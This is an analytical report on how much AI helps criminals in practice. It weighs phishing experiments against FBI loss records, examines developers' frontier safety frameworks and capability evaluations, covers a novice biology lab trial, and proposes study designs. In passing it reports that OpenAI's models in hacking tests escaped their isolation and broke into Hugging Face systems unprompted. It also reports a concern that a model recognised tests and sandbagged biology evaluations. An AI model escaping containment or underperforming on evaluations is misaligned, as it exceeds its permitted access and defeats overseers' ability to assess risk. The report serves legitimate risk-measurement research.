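Criminals may also be slow to use AI in the steps that produce money. On the forum studied in *All the Pieces Matter!*, posts about tools and techniques mentioned AI before ChatGPT was released. AI first appeared in posts about carrying out fraud 18 months after the release, and in posts about extracting the money 27 months after it. If this reflects what criminals were doing, loss records for 2025 would show only the beginning of AI's effect.

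Field totals can also overstate how much AI helps attackers. Hughes and colleagues suggest that AI's most important effect on cybercrime may be economic, if layoffs and a weak job market push skilled developers into fraud. Attacks would then increase because of AI, but this wouldn't count as misuse uplift, since the new criminals might not use AI at all.

### Three kinds of reasons

Perfect data would eliminate only some of these reasons. The table sorts them by whether the studies measure different quantities, the studies measure them badly, or conditions changed between measurements.

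| Kind | Reason | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Different quantities | Experiments count clicks, while records count breaches or money | Mules and banks can absorb extra clicks |
| Different quantities | Field totals include attacks without AI and breaches without phishing | Makes the field effect look small |
| Different quantities | Click rates leave out cost, volume and later steps | Experiments miss some uplift |
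| Errors in measurement | Weak control emails and small groups | Can exaggerate the laboratory ratio |
| Errors in measurement | Warned staff and exemptions from filters | Could raise or lower the ratio |
| Errors in measurement | Undetected AI use and unreported losses | Hides uplift in field data |
| Changes over time | Better models and wider adoption | Makes older results too low |
| Changes over time | Better defences and a shift to phone calls | Holds down recorded email losses |

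A rough calculation suggests that laboratory and field estimates differ mainly because they measure different quantities. The best-known experiment found that AI increased clicks by 350%, and the fairest comparison at Braunschweig showed an 80% increase. If 14% of campaigns use AI, an 80% increase for those campaigns is an 11% increase across all phishing and about 3% across all breaches, so measurement error isn't needed to explain the drop from 80% to 3%.

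Dilution can't reconcile every published figure, however. If 86% of attacks used AI, as KnowBe4 reported for the six months to early 2026, and AI made each of them 2.5 times as likely to succeed, there would be 2.3 times as many successful attacks as without AI. Reported losses from business email compromise rose by only 3% between 2023 and 2025. The periods don't match exactly, and some attackers already used AI in 2023. But if AI use had risen from none in 2023 to 86% of attacks in 2025, other changes would have had to cut losses by about 55% to keep the rise to 3%. It's more likely that AI does little to improve the success of most attacks that use it.

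## What the gap means for dangerous-capability evaluations

AI developers have to decide how to release a model before any attacker has used it, so they have no telemetry or loss records. They rely instead on dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model could help someone cause serious harm. Phishing is one of the few kinds of misuse with both experiments and field records, so comparing the two helps show how far to trust these evaluations.

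### From a test score to a decision

A capability score means little by itself. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports that in the security company Irregular's test of complete simulated cyberattacks, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 finished 36.7% of its runs and Claude Opus 4.8 finished 16.6%. Neither percentage measures how many more companies criminals could break into. Developers' published safety frameworks describe how they use such scores to make decisions.

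Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) begins with threat scenarios, the main ways a model could lead to severe harm. For each one, the company defines a "critical capability level", the minimum a model must be able to do for the scenario to become a serious risk. Testers then run "early warning evaluations", giving the model tools and extra computing power like those an attacker might add. A result above an "alert threshold", which is meant to give warning before a model reaches the critical level, leads to a closer assessment. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, crossed the alert threshold for hacking but not the critical level, according to ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*.

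If a model reaches a critical level, Google DeepMind adds safeguards such as monitoring, user verification and protection against theft of the model's weights. It releases the model only if it judges the remaining risk acceptable.

Google DeepMind's framework uses two baselines. According to a note to the definitions, uplift means additional harm compared with a world without generative AI, the same baseline used for misuse uplift. But when the company decides whether to release a model that has reached a critical level, it also considers what other public models can do. If a competitor's model is equally capable and has weaker safeguards, Google DeepMind counts the added risk as low. This is the marginal-risk argument, and a weakness here too is that its baseline moves as other public models change.

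OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets High and Critical thresholds for three "tracked categories": biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, a model is Critical for cybersecurity if, with the right tools and access, it can find unknown flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Testers can examine this directly because it describes what the model can do. Google DeepMind's level for hacking instead requires enough uplift to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale", which also depends on who the attackers are and what they would do without AI.

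The burden of proof matters as much as the threshold. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capabilities in its Astra model. On 1 September, after more tests, it said it believed Astra met the threshold. A company that acts when it can't rule out a danger will act earlier and raise more false alarms than one that waits until it is convinced.

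The planned response may also not be ready when a model crosses a threshold. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside analysis of the 2025 version, objects that OpenAI had not yet specified how it would respond to Critical capabilities. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI was preparing another version of the framework and had paused its largest planned training run of one type while it strengthened safeguards.

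According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's first framework required a set of safeguards for each capability level and committed the company to pause if it couldn't put them in place. Anthropic substantially rewrote the policy in February 2026. The July version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), covers industry-wide recommendations, a safety roadmap, and risk reports with rules for external review.

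All these procedures assume that a test reveals what a model can do. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, summarises OpenAI's finding that its newest model showed more signs of recognising tests than an earlier one. He worries that the model may be underperforming on the biology tests, where scores fell slightly. If he is right, those scores understate the risk, whereas comparing AI phishing with a weak control email overstates it.

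### Where phishing and persuasion fit

OpenAI's draft Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, tracked four categories of risk: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and model autonomy. The April 2025 version dropped persuasion. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says the company now handles it through its rules for how models should behave, limits on using its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. The safety report for its newest models, the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), assesses the same three tracked categories as the 2025 framework, which still exclude persuasion.

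Fortune (2025) reported that some critics objected to the removal. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a post on the forum LessWrong, rejects it outright and objects more generally to companies defending only against threats they can describe in detail.

Google DeepMind moved in the opposite direction by adding what it calls an exploratory level for harmful manipulation. A model reaches this level if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes settings during interactions with people, leading to severe harm. Google DeepMind (2026) says its tests for this level focus on direct conversations between people and AI, and that it has used them on Gemini 3 Pro.

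Most phishing doesn't fit that definition, because someone who receives a single AI-written email never interacts with the model. Users of the dating apps in Anthropic's September report did. Phishing could count towards Google DeepMind's hacking level as the first step of a break-in, but only if the attack had a high impact. Ordinary phishing therefore probably falls below both levels, and developers deal with it mainly after release, by detecting misuse and banning accounts.

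This is a defensible way to treat phishing. The harm comes from many separate frauds, so developers, banks and email providers can observe it and adjust their defences. Holding back a frontier model would also prevent little, since small open models were enough to write the tailored emails at Braunschweig. But without a standard test before release, a sudden improvement in models' ability to deceive people might first show up in actual attacks.

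The same defence works less well for persuasion in general. Fraud victims can report what they lost, but no comparable record exists of people whom a chatbot has persuaded of something false. A company that relies on monitoring after release to catch political manipulation therefore has much weaker data to work with.

### Reading a click rate as a forecast

Suppose an analyst in 2023 had known that AI-written emails would draw 4.5 times as many clicks as ordinary phishing, and had used that ratio to predict losses from business email compromise, which the FBI recorded as $2.95 billion that year. The table shows the analyst's predictions for 2025 under different assumptions. All of them assume that criminals had not yet used AI in 2023 and that nothing except their use of AI changed by 2025.

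| AI multiplies success by | Share of attacks using AI | Predicted losses in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5 (the best-known experiment) | 100% | $13.3 billion |
| 4.5 | 14% | $4.4 billion |
| 1.8 (the fairest comparison at Braunschweig) | 14% | $3.3 billion |
| 1.1 (GPT-4 against a professional writer) | 14% | $3.0 billion |

The FBI recorded $3.05 billion in losses for 2025. The first forecast is more than four times too high because it counts every click as a loss and assumes that every criminal uses AI.

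The last forecast is close to the recorded figure, but that doesn't confirm its assumptions, because the second forecast would match just as well if better defences had prevented 31% of the losses.

The phishing results also show that whether AI crosses a threshold can easily depend on the choice of baseline. If a framework required safeguards once AI doubled an attacker's success, the AI spear phishing at Braunschweig would cross the threshold when compared with the human generic email (a ratio of 2.1), but not when compared with the two generic emails combined (1.8) or with the human spear phishing. The first two ratios are uncertain enough that repeating the experiment could put either one on the other side of the threshold.

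### Reading quiet records as proof of safety

The opposite mistake is to conclude that a model is safe because no harm is visible. In April 2026, Anthropic gave its model Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations because of its hacking ability. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, describes sceptics who argued this way about Mythos, pointing out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had matched it on a range of hacking tests and that no cyber catastrophe had followed GPT-5.5's launch.

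Epoch AI discussed this argument in June. In November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. The rise was not a catastrophe and may have been unrelated to either model, but it came only a few months after commentators had treated a quiet period as reassuring. Attackers need time to obtain a model, build tools around it and choose targets.

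Safeguards can also reduce the number of attacks seen in the field. If Anthropic's restrictions kept Claude Mythos Preview away from criminals, attacks using it would have been rare however dangerous the model was. Their rarity would therefore not show that the restrictions could safely be lifted.

A better approach is to ask how likely the records would be to show so little harm if the model were dangerous. Like the flat losses from business email compromise, such records can be evidence against a very large effect but not against a small one. If a model has been available for only two months, or only to trusted users, the records could show little harm at almost any level of danger.

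### A trial of novices in a biology laboratory

Biology has nothing like the FBI's loss records to check a test against. The best available substitute is an experiment that comes closer to real conditions than written questions do. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports such a trial by the research organisation Active Site.

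The researchers recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet plus the leading mid-2025 models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety classifiers. Over eight weeks, participants each worked alone in a real laboratory on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The main outcome was the share of people who completed the three central tasks. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group had produced them.

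| Completed the central tasks | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed when planning the trial | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Forecast by experts and skilled forecasters | 12.0% | 27.0% |
| Observed | 6.6% (5 people) | 5.2% (4 people) |

The trial found no sign that AI helped people finish, but nine successes are too few to settle the question. The ratio between the groups is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have more than doubled success or cut it by about three-quarters. Hong and colleagues calculate that a trial with so few successes would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

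The result is more informative when expressed as a difference. The interval runs from about 10 percentage points in favour of the internet group to about 7 in favour of the AI group. The forecasters expected AI to add 15 points, and the trial makes a gain that large unlikely. Under a framework whose threshold was 15 extra successes per hundred novices, the trial could therefore count as evidence that the models fell short. It would be of little use if the threshold were a doubling of success.

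AI seemed to help with parts of the work. In the cell-culture task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days earlier. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps and found that, for 21 of them, more of the AI group completed the step. In an unplanned analysis of all five tasks combined, they estimated that AI multiplied success at a typical task by about 1.4, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

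Several things could explain why models that had done very well on written biology tests had only a small effect in the laboratory. Experts write those tests in technical language, while a novice may not know what to ask or may miss a wrong answer. The models often produced incorrect DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Some laboratory skills are physical, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Two-fifths of the AI group never uploaded an image to a model, so more practised users might have gained more.

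*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks (2026)* tested novices on written and computer-based work. Ten people without a scientific background answered questions over two months, and 47 with scientific or technical training and programming experience did longer coding tasks. A study like this can show whether AI helps novices find correct answers, but not whether they could do the physical work.

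In both biology and phishing, the apparent effect of AI shrank when researchers moved closer to real conditions. This is a reason to discount test scores, but it doesn't show by how much for a new model. Participants in the laboratory trial used models from mid-2025, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case. In November 2026, OpenAI rated its GPT-6.2 models High for biological and chemical capabilities.

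### Ability and effort in the Mythos review

Epoch AI's review of Claude Mythos Preview distinguishes finding a flaw in software from exploiting it, which means working out how to use the flaw to crash a program or take control of it. Hackers need both skills, and Anthropic had announced a large improvement in both.

The evidence is strong for exploitation. Epoch AI combined about 15 hacking benchmarks, most of which measure this skill, into one index and plotted models' scores over time. Claude Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in scores since early 2025, with a 90% interval from 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

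The belief that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were equal had two sources. Some testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5. Both models also scored near the maximum on many of the older benchmarks, so those benchmarks couldn't distinguish a good model from a much better one.

Epoch AI had no benchmark with room to measure improvement in finding flaws, so it turned to field data and counted the serious flaws that 21 major organisations disclosed. The count was 2.4 times its 2025 level in April 2026 and 3.6 times in May, just after Anthropic had given the model to companies to secure their software. But Anthropic had also provided up to $100 million in credits to pay for the work. If the organisations had tripled their effort, the model would need to be only 1.2 times as productive as earlier tools to produce the May count.

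This is the same confounding that affects counts of phishing emails, except that here the count rose. Other evidence points to a modest gain. Claude Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, a widely used and heavily checked program that its maintainers had already scanned with several AI tools. Epoch AI concludes that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that the newer model's practical advantage may come from raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws are serious.

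Fewer false alarms can still save both attackers and defenders a lot of work. Suppose each reported flaw takes two hours to check. Finding a real one takes ten hours on average if one report in five is real, but only two and a half if four in five are.

In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, reports a significant improvement on simulated attacks with many steps. In one simulated network, Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts, while every other model failed all ten. But Tom Quinn, writing for the news site Digit, reports that AISI could not determine whether the model could attack well-defended systems. OpenAI's Critical threshold describes that ability, and a simulation can show that a model has it only if the simulated defences are as good as those of real companies.

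OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes internal hacking tests in which its models, running with reduced safeguards, got past the controls that isolated them and broke into real systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, though nobody had instructed them to target it. The incident suggests that skills in simulated attacks can carry over to real ones. It doesn't measure misuse uplift, because no criminal was involved and there was no comparison without AI.

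### Models that join test results to attack data

A quantitative risk model tries to use test scores to forecast harm. It breaks an attack into steps, such as those between sending phishing emails and causing losses, and gives each step a probability. Some of the numbers come from records of past attacks, some from tests of AI models, and the rest from expert estimates. SaferAI, a French nonprofit, has built such models for cyberattacks, with experts judging how a given benchmark score would change an attacker's chances at each step.

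An invented example shows how much can depend on those judgements. Without AI, criminals make 10,000 attempts a year to break into companies. They get in 2% of the time, and in 20% of those cases they take control of the network, causing $500,000 in losses each time. That makes 40 successful attacks and $20 million in losses a year. A new AI model then does well on a simulated attack, and three experts estimate what will follow.

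| | Low estimate | Middle estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of attackers who use the model | 10% | 30% | 50% |
| Their chance of taking control once inside | 22% | 30% | 40% |
| Their attempts, compared with before | same | same | twice as many |
| Added losses per year | $0.2 million | $3 million | $30 million |

The test score is the same in all three columns, but the highest forecast is 150 times the lowest. The test provides direct evidence only for the second row, and even there someone has to guess how well performance against a simulated network predicts performance against a real one. The first and third rows depend on criminals' behaviour, which no test of a model can measure.

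The biology trial is a rare check on such estimates. The forecasters predicted about twice the observed success rate for the internet group and about five times the observed rate for the AI group. This is a reason to present expert estimates as wide ranges, though one trial can't show that experts always overestimate AI's effect. Errors also compound when a model multiplies estimates. If five estimates are each double the true value, their product is 32 times too high.

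Google DeepMind researchers have proposed a related approach that estimates how much AI reduces the resources needed for each stage of an attack. Suppose an attack takes an expert 100 hours: 20 to choose a target, 50 to find and exploit a flaw, and 30 to move through the network and steal data. If AI makes the second stage ten times faster, a benchmark of that stage will show a tenfold improvement, but the whole attack will still take 55 hours, which is less than twice as fast as before.

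The saving could nevertheless have a large effect. If the expert's time is worth $100 an hour, an attack that brings in $6,000 loses $4,000 without AI and earns $500 with it. To forecast how many such attacks criminals would carry out, an analyst would also need to know how many targets are worth about $6,000 and how many experts are willing to attack them.

Even with such uncertain inputs, these forecasting models are useful because they show which guess matters most. In the example, an analyst who learned that only 10% of attackers would adopt the AI model could rule out the highest forecast. A test score alone can't be corrected this way. But a figure like "$3 million a year" looks like a measurement when a summary omits its range.

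### Whether to wait for evidence of harm

Some researchers think that developers and governments should restrict a model only when someone has shown that it adds harm beyond what existing tools allow. Others think that for rare catastrophes, waiting for such evidence means acting too late.

One argument for requiring demonstrated harm before restricting a model is that a safeguard that blocks hacking requests also blocks people who are trying to secure their own systems. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), which reflects discussions among AI companies, says that firms must weigh the benefits of access for defenders. Restrictions on one model also achieve little if attackers can use another. And the predictions that would justify acting early have a mixed record. The best-known phishing experiment suggested a far larger effect than is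 consistent with the loss records, and forecasters expected AI to help novice biologists much more than it did.

People who hold this view can also ask their opponents what evidence would change their minds. If opponents treat a rise in attacks as proof of danger and a quiet year as only a sign that the danger has yet to arrive, no result could justify lifting a restriction.

The case for acting early depends on how little we can learn about the risk of a rare event from years in which it doesn't happen. Suppose that a type of catastrophe happens on average once in 100 years, and that AI may have doubled the rate to once in 50. The chance of ten years without one would be about 90% at the old rate and 82% at the new rate. Someone who initially thought the two rates equally likely would still put the chance of the higher rate at about 47% after those ten years. A doubling of phishing would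 be much easier to notice, because the FBI receives almost 200,000 complaints about it a year.

Early action can also be worthwhile when the probability of a catastrophe is tiny. If a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion, a safeguard that costs $50 million a year pays for itself by lowering the annual risk by 1 in 20,000, a change too small to detect in any experiment or attack record. But because nobody can show that a risk is below 1 in 20,000, the same reasoning could justify almost any safeguard against almost any imagined catastrophe. Limiting its use requires a plausible threat scenario and a test that a model could fail.

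The 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report, a review of the science, calls this an "evidence dilemma". Early measures may prove useless or harmful, while waiting may leave society unprepared. Evidence can arrive quickly. According to foxphilip's *5 Takes on Mythos*, the 2025 edition discussed AI hacking in largely hypothetical terms, while the 2026 edition covers real incidents, including partly autonomous attacks by state groups.

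The kind of harm determines which side has the better argument. Demonstrated harm is a reasonable standard for phishing because the losses are frequent and mostly limited, and developers can tighten safeguards on a hosted model after its release. For a biological attack that could kill many people, the first clear field evidence might be the attack itself, so developers have to act on test results. They also can't recall a model once they have released its weights.

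Hacking falls between the two. Attacks are frequent enough to count, but a single one can do great damage, and defenders need time to repair software before criminals can exploit it. OpenAI calls the present a "defender's window", in which defenders can use advanced models before attackers have wide access to similar ones. That argument supports delaying wide access for months while companies fix the flaws that a new model finds, but not restricting it permanently. Epoch AI's review suggests a way to judge how long the delay should be. If the main advance is in exploiting known flaws, the right length depends on how quickly organisations install repairs, which they can measure without waiting for an attack.

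## Study designs that would measure uplift in real attacks

No study has yet traced attackers' use of AI through to their victims' losses. Researchers could get closer to this by repeating the workplace experiments with better controls, or by using records of real attacks that companies and governments hold but rarely combine.

### A repeated workplace experiment

Each existing workplace experiment tested only the models available at one time. Researchers could repeat such an experiment every six months in several organisations, using a list of lures fixed in advance, such as a parcel notice and an invitation to speak at a conference. For each lure, human professionals and the newest AI model would write emails from the same instructions and the same information about the recipient. The researchers would then randomly assign employees to receive the human or the AI version and record who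 clicked, who entered a password and who reported the email.

Every round needs human-written emails for comparison, because employees can change between rounds too. When Braunschweig's password email drew fewer clicks than similar ones in 2024, Czybik and colleagues suggested that staff had become more aware, and also that more of them might have been on holiday. If human-written emails drew clicks from 10% of recipients in one round and 7% in the next, while AI-written emails drew 8% both times, AI would have gone from 0.8 to 1.1 times the human rate, but the AI rate alone would show no progress.

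To measure how many people would enter a password after clicking, a study needs a fake login page that records that someone typed a password without storing the password itself. In the Braunschweig study, clicking led to a training page, so nobody knows how many people would have entered one. The follow-up survey was no substitute because only 19 people completed it, under 4% of those who clicked.

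A single report can lead the security team to delete every copy of an email. If each recipient has a 5% chance of reporting, an email sent to 100 people is almost certain to be reported, but a tailored email sent to only one person has a 95% chance of going unreported. Tailoring could therefore help attackers even if it didn't make anyone more likely to click.

### How many people each group needs

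The number of people required depends mainly on how small a difference the researchers want to detect. For two click rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, each group needs about

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, so if the true rates were equal, the experiment would have a 5% chance of wrongly finding a difference. The 0.84 sets the power, the chance of detecting a difference of the assumed size, at 80%.

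| Rates to tell apart | People per group |
|---|---|
| 12% and 54% clicking | 16 |
| 4% and 10% clicking | 280 |
| 4% and 5% clicking | 6,700 |
| 1.8% and 2.2% entering a password | 15,700 |

The last row takes the 4% and 5% click rates and assumes that 44% of those who click go on to enter a password, as at the American university that Bethany and colleagues studied. An experiment large enough to compare clicks can therefore be much too small to compare stolen passwords. Two groups of 15,700 are more people than most organisations employ, so several would have to pool their results. (The formula is only rough for groups as small as 16.)

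Adding recipients doesn't make up for too few lures. Suppose AI's advantage over human writers varies from lure to lure with a standard deviation of two percentage points. An average over three lures would then typically miss the true average by about 1.2 points, however many people received each email. With 20 lures, the typical error would be about 0.4 points.

Employees could spoil the experiment by warning each other or recognising lures from earlier rounds, and human writers could spoil it by secretly using AI. Exempting the emails from spam filters would again hide any effect AI has on delivery, but researchers could send a random half of the emails through the normal filter.

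Privacy rules are a harder obstacle. The Braunschweig researchers needed approval from data protection officers at both institutions. They did not ask employees for consent because the training was mandatory, and they analysed clicks only in aggregate. Tracking whether the same person clicked, entered a password and reported the email requires a record for each person, identified at least by a code number. An employer or staff council may refuse this.

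Even a perfect version of this experiment would compare messages rather than attackers. To compare attackers, researchers would need to give AI to some of them at random, as in RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*. The UK's AI Security Institute commissioned that trial to learn how much AI helps attackers below expert level. Its 157 participants attempted cybersecurity challenges between September 2025 and January 2026. Researchers could combine the two approaches by recruiting 100 writers of varied skill, giving a random half AI, and sending everyone's emails to employees. The difference in results between the halves would be the uplift for writers like these, including any gain from producing more emails.

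### Comparisons around a change in access

A sudden change in who can use a model can partly stand in for random assignment. *Exposing the Impact of GenAI for Cybercrime* (Luu and Samuel, 2025) tests for a jump in cybercrime when OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, fitting separate trend lines to weekly reports from before and after that date. On AbuseIPDB, where system administrators report internet addresses involved in attacks, reports jumped by about 1.12 million a week, roughly a quarter above the earlier trend. On Chainabuse, which collects reports of cryptocurrency scams, they jumped by about 720 a week, roughly three-quarters above the earlier trend.

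The jump was immediate, which is a reason to doubt that language models caused it, because criminals need time to learn a new tool. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX had also gone bankrupt less than three weeks earlier, which could have attracted scams aimed at its customers. Luu and Samuel controlled for the price of Bitcoin, but that wouldn't remove such an effect. *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (2025) points out that the Anti-Phishing Working Group's count of phishing attacks fell and then stayed roughly stable, which doesn't fit a surge caused by language models.

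Luu and Samuel acknowledge that a control series (data on something the release shouldn't affect) would help rule out other explanations. A method called difference-in-differences subtracts the change in the control series from the change in the series of interest. The table shows invented numbers for a new model that is good at exploiting software flaws but doesn't help with stolen passwords.

| Break-ins per month | Before release | After release | Change |
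|---|---|---|---|
| Through software flaws | 200 | 260 | +60 |
| With stolen passwords | 150 | 180 | +30 |
| Difference between the changes | | | +30 |

A simple before-and-after comparison would attribute 60 extra break-ins a month to the model. Difference-in-differences would attribute 30, assuming that both kinds of break-in would otherwise have risen by the same number. If both would instead have risen by the same percentage, 20%, the model added only 20. Analysts should choose between these assumptions before they see the results, by checking which fitted earlier months better. If the release led attackers to switch from stolen passwords to software flaws, the control series would fall and the method would exaggerate the model's effect.

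Researchers have already used this method to study legitimate uses of AI. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025) compared countries where Change.org's writing tool arrived early with Australia, which got it eleven weeks later. AI changed the petitions but not how well they did. *Beyond Code* (2025) used Italy's ban on ChatGPT, which began on 31 March 2023, to study software developers, with France or Portugal as the control. The ban would be less useful for studying phishing, because attackers emailing Italians could have worked from a country where ChatGPT was still available.

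A study of hacking could use the dates of two Anthropic releases in 2026. In April the company gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, and on 9 June it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public. If criminals' use of these models increased attacks on software flaws, the increase should have come after the June release. An increase that began in April would point to another cause, possibly the surge in disclosed flaws that Epoch AI recorded that spring, since a public disclosure can show attackers which unrepaired systems to try.

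A study of the June release would measure the combined effect of the model and its safeguards, because Anthropic's safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model. Attackers also had other AI tools before June, so the study would estimate only what the new model added to those tools, not the full uplift over having no AI.

Open-weight models create a similar problem in any study that compares people with and without access to a hosted model. If 60% of attackers in both groups can already get the same help from a model on their own computers, a new hosted model helps only the other 40%, and the study would measure about 40% of AI's effect. For phishing, the measured share could be even smaller, because small open models can already write tailored emails.

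Other tools can spread at the same time as AI. *Read This Paper to Get $50 Million* (2026), a study of scam messages posted on Reddit, found a sharp rise between 2022 and 2023 in scams that ask for a reply. ChatGPT became widely available in that period, but so did phishing kits, which give unskilled criminals ready-made websites and messages. A control series can separate the effect of AI from that of the kits only if the kits affected it as much as they affected the scams.

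AI developers know exactly when they ban an account, so a researcher could compare an attacker's phishing before and after a ban with that of attackers who kept their accounts. But investigators may be most likely to notice attackers at their busiest, so activity might have fallen even without the ban. A developer with more suspicious accounts than it can investigate at once could avoid this problem by investigating them in random order. Comparing the first batch with those still waiting would show the effect of earlier investigation without deliberately leaving any known attacker active.

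### Linking developers' records with email data

If AI developers and email providers combined their records, researchers could follow an AI-assisted phishing campaign from the attacker's request to the recipient's click, which neither type of company can do alone.

The developer would list the web domains and sender addresses that appear in banned accounts, with dates. The email provider would search for messages that used them and count how many it delivered, how many drew clicks and how many were reported by recipients. Researchers could then compare each attacker's results before and after the first recorded use of AI, with attackers not known to use AI as the control group.

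Anthropic has taken a first step by sharing some of its analysis of 832 banned accounts with Verizon for the 2026 breach report. Guru and colleagues extracted 13,873 actions from summaries of what the attacker behind each account did, and matched them to MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attack techniques. Their risk score adds its parts instead of multiplying them, so someone who built working malware can score highly even if there is no evidence that they used it. This makes sense for deciding which accounts deserve attention, but Guru and colleagues state that the scores don't predict whether an attack will succeed. Researchers could use linked records to test whether high-scoring attackers do more damage.

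The links would cover only attackers who were caught by a developer and left something to match. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a database of failures by AI agents, does not treat a missing link to another catalogue as evidence of absence, and a study of attackers would need the same rule. Some of the control group would be using AI undetected, which would make the measured effect too small. Attackers might also buy better tools or choose new targets when they start using AI, which could make the measured effect too large.

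Both sets of records contain personal information, including details about victims. Under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, the companies would need a legal basis for sharing it. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) reports that organisations are unsure about their liability when they document and share AI incidents, and that no dedicated, secure system exists for reporting them. A developer may also hesitate to produce evidence that its model contributed to an expensive fraud.

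A neutral organisation could reduce the privacy problem. The developer and the email provider would use the same secret key to turn domain names into codes. The organisation, which would not have the key, would match the codes and publish only totals for large groups of attackers. Neither company would have to hand over conversations or the names of people who clicked. Some legal questions would remain, but the data would be much less sensitive.

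### Recording AI use in every incident

Companies that investigate break-ins could add a question about AI to the form they complete for every case. The answers should include "looked for evidence, none found" and "did not look". Databases of AI incidents can't provide these answers, because they collect only cases in which someone already suspects AI. The table shows what 1,000 forms might contain.

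| What the investigator recorded | Cases |
|---|---|
| Evidence that the attacker used AI | 60 |
| Looked for evidence, none found | 240 |
| Did not look, or lacked the records to tell | 700 |

Today a company might publish only the 60 cases. In the full table, investigators found evidence of AI in 20% of the cases they examined. The share across all 1,000 cases may be lower, because investigators may look hardest where they already suspect AI. Depending on the 700 unexamined cases, it could be anywhere from 6% to 76%. The company could narrow this range by thoroughly examining 200 randomly chosen cases. If 40 of them contained evidence of AI, the 95% interval would run from about 15% to 26%.

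Investigators, like text detectors, will miss some AI use, so the company would need to correct its figure for missed cases. Comparing the corrected figure with AI's share of attempted attacks would show whether attacks that use AI succeed more often, but not whether AI is the reason.

The FBI made a start in its 2025 report, which labels 803 of 191,561 phishing complaints and 135 of 24,768 business email compromise complaints as related to AI. The bureau told The Register that it relies on complainants' statements and the keywords they use, according to Shadow AI Watch. The lack of a label is therefore only weak evidence that the attacker did not use AI.

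The FBI's figures also show how easily such labels can mislead. The average loss in business email compromise complaints was about $123,000 overall and $224,000 in those linked to AI. For phishing, the averages were about $1,100 and $12,800. AI may have helped criminals steal more, but victims who lose a lot also have more reason to find out how the fraud worked. With only 135 cases, a few very large losses could also have raised the average.

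Several organisations have proposed better records. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) recommends standard procedures for responding to incidents, including those in which AI is the attacker's tool. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, wants a police taskforce to log criminal groups' use of AI, as reported in Decision Marketing's *Alan Turing Institute calls for new AI Crime Taskforce*. Researchers could use such a log to calculate the share of groups that use AI only if it also included groups that don't appear to use it.

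The more detail the form asks for, the harder it is to complete. The UK AI Security Institute's *An evaluation framework for AI misuse in fraud and cybercrime* notes that reports of AI-enabled fraud don't always specify which model criminals used or how well existing defences worked, so it would be useful to ask about both. But some facts are hard to establish when an incident is first reported, and *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) suggests making those fields optional or leaving them for a follow-up. Evidence of AI use may also emerge late, so investigators should be able to update their answer.

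### What reporting laws will reveal

California and the EU require reports of serious AI incidents, but neither law will provide a denominator for phishing. Under California's SB 53, developers of frontier models must report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to the National Law Review. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) says these incidents include harm from a "catastrophic risk" and death or injury caused by loss of control of a model. An analysis for the California State Assembly describes catastrophic risks as those that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The average loss from a business email compromise reported to the FBI in 2025 would have to be about 8,000 times larger to reach $1 billion.

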